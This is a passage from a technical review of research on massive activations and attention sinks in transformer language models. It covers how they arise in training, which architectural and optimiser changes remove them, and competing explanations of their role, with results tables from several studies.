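| 64 | 0.07 |

Mao and colleagues do not give the lengths of their ten sentences. If the sentences had about five tokens each, a score of 0.46 would mean that no sink was left. With 20 tokens each, the first token would still receive two and a half times its uniform share, even without massive activations.

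## Training and design choices that create or prevent massive activations

Zeroing the massive activations breaks LLaMA-2-7B, but its weights adapted to them during training, and a model with a different design or training recipe might work without them. Researchers test this by training models from scratch with one choice changed. In every run, they should measure the largest activation and check whether the attention sink remains.

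### How massive activations grow during training

Models have no massive activations at the start of training. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked the growth of these activations in the nine Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion parameters). At 37 or more points in each model's 143,000 training steps, they ran ten texts through the model and divided the largest value in each layer by the layer's median.

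By the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3,200 in the largest. The smallest model therefore has no massive activations under the usual definition. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues dropped that definition's fixed thresholds because a few values in the smallest model are still far larger than the rest.

How the ratio changes during training depends on the layer. In the middle layers, it rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly, like a logarithm, and is still rising when training ends. In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, it peaks within about 60,000 steps and then declines. The decline could come from the large value shrinking or the median growing, and the published curves do not distinguish these cases.

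One formula fits both courses:

f(t) = A e^(−λx) log(x) + K, with x = γt + t₀

Here t is the training step, and the other five letters are constants fitted separately to each layer. With λ near zero, the curve is almost a pure logarithm, and with a larger λ, it peaks and then decays towards K. The fit explains 98.4% of the variation on average across 188 layers.

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues then tried to predict the constants from a model's design alone. They could explain up to 85% of the variation in K in layers held out from the fit, but could not predict γ, which largely sets when the peak occurs. They conclude that designers could plan a model's massive activations in advance.

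All 188 layers come from nine models with nearly the same design. Depth, width and the number of heads grow together in these models, so the data can hardly show which of them matters. For the middle layers, the constant K is an extrapolation, because their ratios are still rising at the last step. The formula predicts that these ratios will later fall back to K, which nobody has observed.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports absolute sizes rather than ratios. The largest value per layer, averaged over the layers, grew from 8.7 to 320 over 56 checkpoints of Pythia-410M. Training therefore produced the large values in this model, but longer training does not always make them larger. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues doubled the training text of a seven-billion-parameter model, its largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848, while its sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 63.3%.

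### The optimiser and the softmax

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, attribute massive activations to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's own gradients, which plain gradient descent (SGD) does not do. Kaul and colleagues suspected that scaling each parameter's update separately lets a few dimensions of the residual stream grow much larger than the rest.

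To test the idea, they built OrthoAdam, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates:

1. Multiply the gradient g by a fixed random rotation Q.
2. Compute Adam's running averages and its update from Qg.
3. Rotate the update back with Qᵀ and apply it to the weights.

A random rotation mixes all the coordinates, so no single parameter gets an update scaled to itself alone.

They also changed the softmax, so that a head no longer has to assign all of its attention. Their version, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

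weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (1 + Σ_k e^(s_k))

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator has the same effect as adding an imaginary token whose score and value vector are always zero. If the scores of all the real tokens are very negative, their attention weights are close to zero, and so is the head's output.

The table shows results for GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. The activation values are the largest in each layer, averaged over layers. The last column gives the share of cases, across all heads and attending tokens, in which the first token receives the most attention.

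| Training | Perplexity | Largest activation, first token | Largest activation, other tokens | First token attended to most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.9 | 7,018 | 1,015 | 52.7% |
| Softmax-1 | 22.7 | 1,134 | 968 | 2.4% |
| OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 4,285 | 433 | 42.4% |
| Both | 22.8 | 318 | 262 | 1.9% |

Kaul and colleagues' separate measurements for first and later tokens suggest that softmax-1 nearly eliminates the excess specific to the first token, while OrthoAdam shrinks the large activations at other tokens without removing that excess. In the standard model, the first token's largest value is about seven times that of other tokens. With softmax-1 it is only 1.2 times as large, and the large values that remain occur at many tokens, like outlier features. OrthoAdam more than halves the values at other tokens but leaves the first token's about ten times as large as theirs. Kaul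 and colleagues draw a different conclusion, that the softmax causes the sink, the optimiser causes the large activations, and the two problems are unrelated.

On this reading, the softmax accounts for most of the massive activations, and the optimiser for most of the outlier features. Kaul and colleagues partly allow for this, since they consider it plausible that the most extreme values at the first token are linked to the attention sink.

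OrthoAdam's effect also depends on the normalisation. The models in the table use a form of RMSNorm with a single learned gain for the whole vector, instead of one gain per dimension. In shorter runs with softmax-1 and this single gain, changing from Adam to OrthoAdam lowered the largest activation from 432 to 43.5. With one gain per dimension, as in LLaMA models, the same change raised it from 629 to 737. Separate gains probably single out individual dimensions again, which the rotation was meant to prevent. In a small LLaMA-2-style model, OrthoAdam on its own had almost no effect.

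The runs with other optimisers also suggest that Adam promotes outlier features. Under SGD with momentum, the largest activation was 17.8, but training took eight times as many steps. All of these runs used softmax-1, which had already removed most of their sinks, so they provide little evidence about massive activations in a model with an ordinary softmax.

The causal mask determines where the sink forms. When Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens of a GPT-2 model attend to each other freely, the fifth token became the sink instead of the first. Removing the position encoding weakened the sink but did not eliminate it.

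### Giving each head a key and value of its own

In LLaMA-2-7B, massive activations give every head a nearly constant key and a nearly constant value. Sun, Chen and colleagues asked whether a model would still develop massive activations if it had these vectors from the start. They gave each head a learned key k′ and a learned value v′, which are ordinary parameters and do not depend on the text. For a query q, the head's output becomes

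( Σ_i e^(q·k_i/√d) v_i + e^(q·k′/√d) v′ ) / ( Σ_i e^(q·k_i/√d) + e^(q·k′/√d) )

The sums run over the tokens that q can attend to, and d is the dimension of a key. The pair acts like an extra token that is always present, so no token of the text has to serve as the attention sink.

They trained three GPT-2 models on about 2 billion tokens each: a standard model, one with a learned token in front of every text, and one with the extra keys and values. Only the third had no massive activations. Its largest values grew gradually from layer to layer, and most of the attention went to the extra key k′ even in layer 1. The learned token did not prevent massive activations because it still passes through the residual stream like any other token and needs them to get its constant key.

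All three models performed equally well, with a reported validation perplexity of 3.04. That figure is almost certainly the logarithm of the perplexity, because a true perplexity of 3 would be implausibly good for a GPT-2 model. The actual perplexity would be about 21.

Three simpler changes failed to remove the massive activations:

- Fixing k′ and v′ at zero, which is the same as softmax-1.
- Adding one learned coordinate to the queries and keys, which shifts the attention scores by position.
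- Adding a learned vector v′ to the head's output after the softmax.

The successful version is the only one that adds a learned vector in an amount that depends on the query. Zero vectors add nothing to the output, the extra coordinate changes the attention scores but adds no new value vector, and a vector added after the softmax is the same at every token.

The first failure seems to contradict Kaul and colleagues, whose softmax-1 models lost most of the excess at the first token. The results may differ because the two teams measured different things. Sun, Chen and colleagues plotted the ten largest values in each layer without separating the tokens, so values that are large at many tokens would still appear. In both experiments, softmax-1 may have removed the massive activations and left the outlier features. Plotting the first token separately would settle the question.

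### Retraining a seven-billion-parameter model

Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran the most systematic experiments. They retrained a model of LLaMA-2-7B's size and design many times, changing one setting in each run, and measured perplexity on C4, the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens, and the largest activation. A head counts toward their sink ratio if any token in the first half of the text receives an average attention weight above 0.3, so the sink need not be the first token.

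| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| MLP with GeLU, no gate | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer instead of the MLP | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalisation, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
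| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Conditional gate, one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Conditional gate, one per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

### Optimiser settings and attention heads

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Without it, the largest activation more than tripled, presumably because nothing limited the growth of the few large weights that produce it. The increase did not strengthen the sink, since RMSNorm removes nearly all of the extra size.

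The learning rate affects both the sink ratio and the largest activation. At a quarter of the baseline rate, the sink ratio was 18.6% and the largest activation was 1,447. At twice the baseline rate, which gave the best perplexity of the five rates tried, they were 51.5% and 3,773. Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat the sink ratio as a sign of how well training is going, but their own results support this only for some settings. Keeping the learning rate high to the end of training raised the sink ratio to 56.8% but worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7, and the GeLU model matched the baseline's perplexity with 1.5 times as many sinks.

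The size of the attention heads matters more than their number. When the total width of all heads was held at 4,096, a model with 512 heads of 8 dimensions each had a sink ratio of 11.0% and a largest activation of 1,205, while one with 16 heads of 256 dimensions had 52.1% and 3,429. A larger head has more dimensions in which to separate the sink's key from all the others. The analysis of Pythia by Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues agrees with this, predicting higher final ratios for models with fewer heads relative to their width.

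### The MLP

The gated MLP writes the massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B. LLaMA models produce these values through quadratic amplification, but a model can have massive activations without it. The GeLU version has no gate and so no quadratic growth, yet its largest activation was nearly as high as the baseline's.

The design does change how quickly the values build up. One model used a single linear layer, which multiplies its input by one matrix, and the attention-only model used further attention blocks in place of its MLPs. In both models, the values reached 600 to 700 by accumulating over many layers instead of appearing in one step. Both also had more sinks than the baseline, so a sink does not need values in the thousands.

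Qiu and colleagues tested a smaller change in models with 2 billion parameters. They kept the gated MLP but replaced SiLU with a sigmoid, whose output cannot exceed 1, so a hidden unit no longer grows with the square of the input. The largest activation fell from 6,000 to 1,300, and the loss rose slightly, by 0.011.

### Normalisation

Three of the runs changed the normalisation. Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm at the end of each block, before the result joins the residual stream:

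h ← h + RMSNorm(F(RMSNorm(h)))

If the learned gains are about 1, each block can now add at most 64 to any dimension of a 4,096-dimensional stream. Reaching 520 would take at least nine blocks, so the single large jump of the standard design is impossible, yet the sink ratio barely changed.

The query-key variant keeps the RMSNorm at the end of the block but normalises only the queries and keys at the beginning, instead of the block's whole input. This lowered the largest activation to 92, below the usual threshold of 100, and left the sink ratio at 42.0%.

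DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that acts on each number separately:

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

It limits large values, as RMSNorm does, but a large value in one dimension no longer shrinks the others. Massive activations therefore can't produce a nearly constant vector, which removes that reason for them to develop during training. The largest activation was 153, yet the sink ratio rose to 61.0%.

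Released models support the query-key result better than the plain sandwich result. OLMo-2-7B, in which Owen and colleagues found no massive activations, normalises its queries, its keys and the outputs of its blocks, but not their inputs. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise both the inputs and the outputs of their blocks but still have massive activations, which reach almost 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B. The limit of 64 per block holds only while the gains stay near 1, and training can make them much larger, so output normalisation alone evidently does not guarantee that a model will avoid massive activations.

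Studies also disagree on whether DynamicTanh worsens performance. In the 7B runs, its perplexity was 10.0, slightly better than the baseline. Qiu and colleagues found that it raised the loss of their 2B model by 0.259, which corresponds to about 30% higher perplexity. Learning rates probably explain much of the difference. Their baseline trained well at a rate of 0.0043, but the DynamicTanh model quickly diverged at that rate and converged only at 0.0005, about a ninth of the baseline's. The 7B runs used 0.0003 for both models. DynamicTanh may do little harm at low learning rates and still be a poor choice for training at high ones.

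### Gated attention

A gate on the attention output is the most effective way to remove both the sink and the massive activations. After a head has computed its output in the usual way, the model multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1:

gated output = σ(w·h) × head output

Here h is the current token's normalised vector, w is a learned vector and σ is the logistic function. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing regardless of which tokens it attends to, so it no longer needs a harmless token to attend to.

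With one gate per head, the 7B model's sink ratio fell to 6.4% and its largest activation to 186, with no increase in perplexity. A separate gate for every coordinate of the head's output worked equally well. A single gate per token, shared by all heads, lowered the largest activation to 316, but the sink ratio was still 31.2%. Heads need to contribute different amounts at a given token, and a shared gate scales them all equally.

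The gate also has to depend on the token's current state. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried gates with fixed learned values, gates that depend only on the token's position, and gates that depend only on its original embedding. All of them left sink ratios of 31% to 44% and activations of 1,755 to 1,966.

These runs confirm a result from a model trained for much longer. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on 3.5 trillion tokens and found no attention sink when the gate depended on the query and was often close to zero. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that in the 15-billion-parameter model, the sink score fell from 46.7% to 4.8% and the mean largest activation fell from about 1,053 to about 94. A gate shared by all heads also lowered the activations but left a sink score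 of 30.1%, a pattern very close to that in the 7B runs.

Gating attention reduces massive activations by different amounts in different models. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, the layer average in a gated Pythia-410M never exceeded 69.4 during training, and the maximum in a Qwen model with a billion parameters dropped from 17,536 to 378. In the 2B models of Qiu and colleagues, gating only reduced the peak from 6,000 to 2,800. They attribute most of what remains to dimensions that are large at nearly all tokens, which they call residual sinks and older work calls outlier features. An attention gate creates no incentive for training to remove these.

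*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* found an exception in four models with about a million parameters each, where gating did not have its published effect. Models that small differ from the others in so many ways that this is weak evidence against gating.

Peng and colleagues note that gating increases memory use during training, because it adds a linear layer to every attention block and that layer's activations have to be stored.

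### Limiting the values directly

Simply capping large values works badly. Qiu and colleagues trained their 2B model on 120 billion tokens while capping every value in the residual stream at a set limit. With a limit of 100 or less, training diverged early. With a limit of 1,000, the loss jumped repeatedly and ended 0.006 higher than the baseline's.

Limiting the values in the residual stream is much less harmful in a model with gated attention. With a limit of 10, training still converged, and the final loss was only 0.003 higher than that of the gated model without a limit. A transformer can therefore learn without any residual stream value above 10, as long as its attention heads have another way to add almost nothing to the stream.

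Two additions further reduce the large values that remain with gated attention. PreAffine multiplies each dimension by a learned factor just before RMSNorm, so a value can stay moderate in the stream and become very large only inside the normalisation. GatedNorm puts a small learned gate after RMSNorm. In the gated 2B model, PreAffine reduced the peak from 2,800 to 640, and GatedNorm reduced it to 430. Both also improved the loss slightly.

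### Training only on long contexts

The last row of the 7B table comes from a change to the training loss. A model normally learns from its prediction at every position, but in this run it learned only from predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096, and the earlier tokens served as context. The sink ratio fell to 13.0%, while the largest activation rose tenfold to 38,470. When the loss was limited to positions 2,048 to 4,096, the sink ratio was 1.2% and the largest activation was 7,193.

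Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks develop mainly to help with predictions from short contexts. When nearby words are enough, a head can reduce the influence of distant words by putting its spare attention on the first token.

Their sink measurement weakens this conclusion. They computed the sink ratio on 64-token texts in every run, but these models never learned to make predictions at the first 64 positions. The low ratios show that tokens near the start of a text no longer attend heavily to a sink, but tokens beyond position 1,024, where the model did learn to predict, may still do so. Measuring the attention of those later tokens would be a fairer test.

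The activations may become enormous because the loss ignores the first thousand positions. A loss on the prediction at the first token would discourage values too large for the last layers to cancel. The paper does not test this explanation, and the lower value of 7,193 in one of the runs shows that it is incomplete.

### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

The retrained models show that attention sinks and massive activations can each occur without the other. The query-key variant keeps nine tenths of the baseline's sink ratio with no activation above 92. Peng and colleagues independently found the same separation. Their force-sink masking method produced a stronger sink at the first token than the standard model had, with much shorter vectors in the residual stream.

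Sun, Canziani and colleagues say only that such models mark the first token in some other way. A key matrix might pick out first tokens directly by the direction of their vectors, which is similar across first tokens before any large value appears.

Massive activations can also grow while sinks become rarer. This happens in training without weight decay, though a third of the heads still have a sink. Training on long contexts has a stronger effect, but that result is less reliable because it depends on the doubtful measurement with 64 tokens. The evidence that massive activations can exist with almost no sinks is therefore weaker than the evidence for sinks without massive activations.

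In standard models such as Llama 3 8B, the attention sink depends on massive activations, but a model with a different design can form a sink without them.

The 7B experiments are limited to one model size, and nearly all the runs used 100 billion tokens of text, about a twentieth of what LLaMA-2 was trained on. The paper's list of settings gives 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which is only 10 billion, so one of the two figures must be wrong. The baseline's sink ratio is also only half that of LLaMA-2-7B, which is above 92%. The paper reports a single result for each setting and no measure of chance variation, so small differences, such as 44.7% against 46.0%, could be due to chance.

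Only perplexity results support the claim that either phenomenon can be removed without harming the model. It is also unclear whether massive activations are gone in some of the runs. The values of 520 and 153 are above 100, but whether they count as massive also depends on the medians, which the paper does not report.

### Learned sink terms and gates in released models

Developers have started to build both kinds of change into the models they release. OpenAI's gpt-oss has a learned sink term, a number b for each head that enters the denominator of the softmax:

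weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^b + Σ_k e^(s_k))

With b = 0 this would be softmax-1. The term absorbs attention that doesn't belong on any token, but it has no value vector, so it adds nothing to the head's output. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash uses the same term.

Published measurements of gpt-oss conflict. Qiu and colleagues report that the learned sink terms take over the role of the attention sink and that massive activations disappear from the text tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found sinks at the first token of gpt-oss-20b, particularly in the middle layers. The sink's strength rose and fell from layer to layer, which they link to the way the model alternates between full attention and attention to nearby tokens only. They suggest that the model still relies on massive activations because its sink term cannot add a constant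 vector.

The evidence favours massive activations in gpt-oss-20b. The largest measurement, from the survey by Chen and colleagues, is 43,008. Qiu and colleagues averaged over all layers for their plots, but this would not hide such a value, since 43,008 in one of the model's 24 layers would still give an average of about 1,800. They do not specify which of the two gpt-oss sizes they examined, so the larger one may behave differently. Massive activations in gpt-oss-20b would be expected from the GPT-2 experiments, where an extra term without a value vector also failed to remove them.

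Gated attention has worked better. Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba, uses it in its full-attention layers. Qiu and colleagues, most of whom work on the Qwen models, found that Qwen3-Next's largest activation was only 38.5 and that its sinks were weaker than those in the other models they examined. Dimension 1572 was still larger than the rest at every token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has no such gate, has values above 1,000 at the first token in dimensions 1423 and 1806. DeepSeek-V3 also has massive activations.

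The gate may not fully explain the lower activations in Qwen3-Next, because most of the model's layers use linear attention, which lowers activations by itself. In the 2B experiments, the peak activation was 6,000 with full attention in every layer, 1,800 in a hybrid with one full-attention layer in four, and 1,100 in the same hybrid with gates. The newer Qwen3.5 models also combine linear layers with gated attention. Of the four that Chen and colleagues measured, three have no massive activations and one does, so the combination makes them rarer but does not always prevent them.

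Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes the same approach further, with 69 linear-attention layers and 24 gated full-attention layers. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, the model's technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks.

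## Rival explanations of what massive activations are for

Researchers disagree about what massive activations are for, partly because they are asking three different questions:

- Does a trained model depend on its massive activations? To test this, researchers change the values in a finished model.
- Would a model trained differently do as well without them? Answering this takes training from scratch.
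- Why does training produce them? The relevant evidence is how they develop, and whether they still develop when researchers change the training signal.

Answering one question does not settle the others. For instance, training may produce massive activations for a reason unrelated to how the finished model uses them.

### A bias that the model needs

Sun, Chen and colleagues regard massive activations as essential bias terms. Their best evidence is that zeroing the values breaks LLaMA-2-7B, while setting them to their mean values does no harm.

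Owen and colleagues repeated both interventions on 18 models, with and without a start token. The table shows WikiText perplexity with the start token for the 17 models that have massive activations.

| Model | Original | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
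| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 |

Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity at least tenfold in nine of the 17 models and by 11% or less in the other eight. Setting them to their means instead changed perplexity by no more than 0.3% in any model, so where the activations matter, they function as constants.

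Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would tolerate having their massive activations set to zero. The damage tended to be worst in models whose values jump in an early layer, stay level and then drop, such as LLaMA-2-7B. Falcon-2-11B, whose values rise in several steps, was barely affected. Gemma 7B is an exception to this pattern, since its largest values spike in the last layer.

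The tolerant models may still depend on massive activations. The team zeroed the values only once, in the layer where they first appear, and a model that produces them in several layers can build them up again. Gemma 2 models produce them over many layers, and Phi-2 and OPT also accumulate them gradually. Zeroing the massive dimensions after every layer would be a better test. The Phi-2 result is also doubtful because, even before the zeroing, Phi-2's perplexity was twice that of the much smaller GPT-2. The team probably caused this by running Phi-2 on 4,096 tokens, double the length it was trained for.

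Removing the start token from Gemma 2 9B eliminated its massive activations and raised perplexity to 122.6, whereas zeroing those activations directly gave a perplexity of 7.09. The start token therefore does more for this model than supply the massive activations.

Owen and colleagues also trained billion-parameter models with the LLaMA design on 100 billion tokens to test whether published remedies prevent massive activations. One remedy, which had worked in GPT-2, gives each attention head a learned key and value. Another is DynamicTanh. A third, target variance rescaling (TVR), rescales the weight matrices during training to keep their spread near a target. Accuracy is the average over seven tests.

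| Training | Largest activation | Median | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Learned keys and values | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| DynamicTanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| TVR | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Learned keys and values, with TVR | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| DynamicTanh with TVR | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

The learned keys and values raised the median activation but did not shrink the largest one. This model's largest activation is only about 490 times the median, so it arguably no longer counts as massive. The extra key received most of the attention in layers 3 to 6, but the start token became the sink again in later layers. An explicit bias therefore does not always fully replace massive activations, which weakens the claim that massive activations only supply a bias.

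### A limit on how much tokens mix

Each attention block updates a token's vector by adding a weighted average of information from other tokens. Over dozens of layers, this averaging could make all the vectors nearly alike. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that attention sinks prevent this over-mixing. A head that attends mostly to the first token, whose value vector is usually short, moves little information between the other tokens.

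*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the rest. RMSNorm could produce the second effect, because the normalized vector that later tokens attend to contains almost nothing specific to the first word.

In the paper's main experiment, removing the sink token's value vector brought the attention sink back even though massive activations were entirely suppressed. This fits the proposed division of roles, because without a value vector the sink token cannot pass its content to other tokens. It also suggests that the sink in a trained model depends less on the massive activations themselves than on keeping that content out of the other tokens.

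The paper also offers a theory of why learned keys and values, gates and changes to normalisation can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. The evidence on normalisation fits this theory, but most of the evidence on gates does not, because gates also reduced the sinks. Adding one gate per head removed most of the sinks in the retrained 7B model. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* found that gating in Pythia-410M weakened the sinks and lowered the largest activation from 643 to 157.

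Massive activations may be useful because they limit mixing, but that does not make them necessary. The 7B model with query-key normalisation has no massive activations and predicts text as well as the baseline, so either over-mixing does little harm to this model or something else prevents over-mixing.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect massive activations to the apparent compression of a model's state in its middle layers. They stack all the tokens' vectors into a matrix and measure how its squared length is spread over independent directions. If M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the total for all the others, one direction must account for at least M/(M + R) of the total. For example, if the first vector is 100 times as long as each of 1,000 others, that share is at least 91%. In Llama 3 8B, when one early MLP's contribution to the first token was removed,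 the entropy of this spread stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. They propose that models mix information in early layers, compress it in middle layers and refine it in late ones. However, one very long vector can produce this kind of compression even if the other tokens' vectors remain just as varied.

### A by-product of pre-norm

Sun, Canziani and colleagues regard massive activations as a by-product of normalising the input to each block. In their view, a trained model uses the nearly constant vector of a spike token like extra parameters, but a model with a different design does not need this vector.

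Their best evidence comes from the same query-key model. That evidence concerns models trained differently, so it is compatible with the collapse of LLaMA-2-7B when its massive activations are set to zero.

Perplexity may not capture all the harm from removing massive activations, though. Learned keys and values did not worsen GPT-2's validation perplexity in the original experiment, but when Owen and colleagues repeated it with 50 billion tokens of training text, the modified model did worse throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. The effect also depends on the method. Their billion-parameter model with both learned keys and values and TVR had no massive activations and beat the standard model by 1.7 percentage points. TVR alone did slightly better than the combination, so removing massive activations probably did not cause the gain.

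### A rigid vector that costs performance

Shi and colleagues argue that massive activations make attention less flexible, because the first token's key barely changes with the context. Their remedy, WeMask, takes the first token's input to attention and zeroes the dimensions with the largest RMSNorm gains.

They applied WeMask to fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B without further training. For the first five tests in the table, they masked every layer after the jump. For the other four, which use versions fine-tuned for mathematics or safety, they masked only one layer. All scores are percentages.

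| Test | No mask | 10% of dimensions masked | 70% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.77 | 54.32 | 54.17 |
| PIQA | 80.30 | 80.69 | 81.01 |
| ARC-Challenge | 86.69 | 87.54 | 86.25 |
| MathQA | 37.25 | 37.76 | 37.49 |
| StrategyQA | 64.15 | 64.24 | 64.22 |
| GSM8K | 20.26 | 21.96 | 22.08 |
| AIME 2022–24 | 5.92 | 6.30 | 7.41 |
| MATH-500 | 43.00 | 43.60 | 42.87 |
| XSTest | 66.22 | 67.18 | 74.00 |

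Most of the gains are below one point. The largest is on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Safety training had made the model refuse too often, and masking reversed this. The gains in mathematics are harder to interpret because the team cut off GSM8K answers after 128 tokens and the others after 512. A mask could raise these scores merely by shortening the answers.

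Results on larger models were mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking without further training lowered all five scores, and the average fell from 64.2% to 63.9%. Fine-tuning with the mask in place raised the average to 64.6%. In Qwen3-8B, masking raised the average from 72.7% to 72.9% without further training and to 73.4% with fine-tuning.

The paper's control experiment is the best argument against the rigidity account. Masking the dimensions with the largest activations lowered the PIQA score from 80.30% to 49.24% and the ARC-Challenge score from 86.69% to 29.10%. If massive activations held the model back, this masking should have helped most. WeMask probably leaves the massive dimensions mostly alone, because they tend to have small gains. Its modest benefits therefore show that the model can do without some dimensions of the first token's vector, but not that the massive ones are harmful.

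### Protection against small changes in the input

Fahradyan and colleagues propose that large activations make a network more robust to adversarial changes, which are tiny changes to the input chosen to alter its prediction. A simple hidden unit switches on when its weighted sum w·x + b rises above zero. The distance from an input x to that switching point is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

A very large entry in the input x usually moves many hidden units further from the point where they switch on or off. Small changes to x then switch fewer units, so the network behaves more like a single linear function near x.

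To test this, they trained image classifiers, trained a small GPT model on Shakespeare, and examined checkpoints of Pythia. In the language models, they perturbed the token embeddings. As training progressed, the largest activations grew, fewer switching points lay near the inputs, and perturbing the embeddings changed fewer predictions.

They then zeroed the four largest activations in the GPT model and the six largest in Pythia-160M. "Unchanged predictions" is the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack, whether or not they were correct.

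| Model | Change | Accuracy | Unchanged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | none | 63.48% | 59.38% |
| GPT | four largest zeroed | 25.98% | 1.95% |
| GPT | four random zeroed | 63.67% | 57.30% |
| Pythia-160M | none | 41.21% | 6.64% |
| Pythia-160M | six largest zeroed | 21.09% | 0.98% |
| Pythia-160M | six random zeroed | 40.55% | 6.05% |

These trained models clearly depend on their largest activations, but whether the activations exist to provide robustness is less clear. Zeroing them also severely reduces ordinary accuracy, and a damaged model that gives its top tokens similar probabilities would change its predictions easily. The paper acknowledges that its proof covers neither attention nor normalisation. In a transformer, RMSNorm fixes the length of each block's input, so enlarging one value cannot push that input arbitrarily far from a switching point.

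The account also fits LLaMA-2-7B poorly, because its massive activations appear at only one or two tokens and so cannot protect every prediction. The language models in this study have large values at every token, which could do so.

The study complicates the by-product account. One of its image classifiers, a ResNet18 without batch normalisation, developed values of about 15,000, so very large activations can arise without pre-norm, although their cause may differ from that in language models.

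### Why training produces them

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that massive activations reduce an unusually large gradient at the sink token. If token t gives the sink token s a weight of a_ts, and g_t is the gradient at that head's output for token t, then the gradient at the sink's value vector is

Σ_t a_ts g_t

A token that receives attention from the whole text also receives gradients from the whole text. In models including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the gradient at the first token's input to attention was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

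RMSNorm weakens this gradient on its way back to the residual stream, because it divides by the vector's root mean square in both the forward and backward passes. In LLaMA-2-7B, the first token's root mean square is about 46 after the jump, compared with about 0.2 for a vector of typical values. For equal gains, the upper limit on the gradient passed back is therefore about 230 times lower at the first token.

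To test the explanation, Chen, Lin and Yao gave the model another way to weaken the gradient. Their method, V-scale, multiplies each value vector v by

‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is a learned number for each head. This weakens the gradient mainly at short value vectors, which sink tokens usually have. In a model with 300 million parameters, the typical ratio of the first token's gradient to the average fell from 40.3 to 5.6. The sink remained, but the first token's vector became much shorter.

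V-scale also changes the value vectors, so the team trained a second version that changed only their gradients. This version also kept a substantial sink and had much smaller activations. This is the best evidence on why training produces massive activations, because the model differed from the standard one only in its training signal.

The experiments also provide evidence on whether models need massive activations. A V-scale model with a billion parameters performed about as well as the standard one on ordinary tests. It was better at finding the right item among several in a 2,048-token text (71.6% accuracy against 65.0%), but results on harder searches for a single item were mixed.

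Starting from a weak sink, the sink and massive activations could strengthen each other during training. The gradient account could therefore be compatible with the usual one, in which massive activations cause the sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that sinks and long first-token vectors emerged together around step 1,000 of Pythia's training.

The account also does not explain why the length is concentrated in a few dimensions. RMSNorm's effect on the gradient depends on the length of the whole vector, so many moderately large values would work equally well. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* confirmed this in a model with 51 million parameters. Removing any one of the large values changed the gradient only as much as expected from the change in total length, and the largest value contributed 5% of the root mean square. By the same calculation, the largest value has much more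 influence in LLaMA-2-7B, where two values supply almost all of the length.

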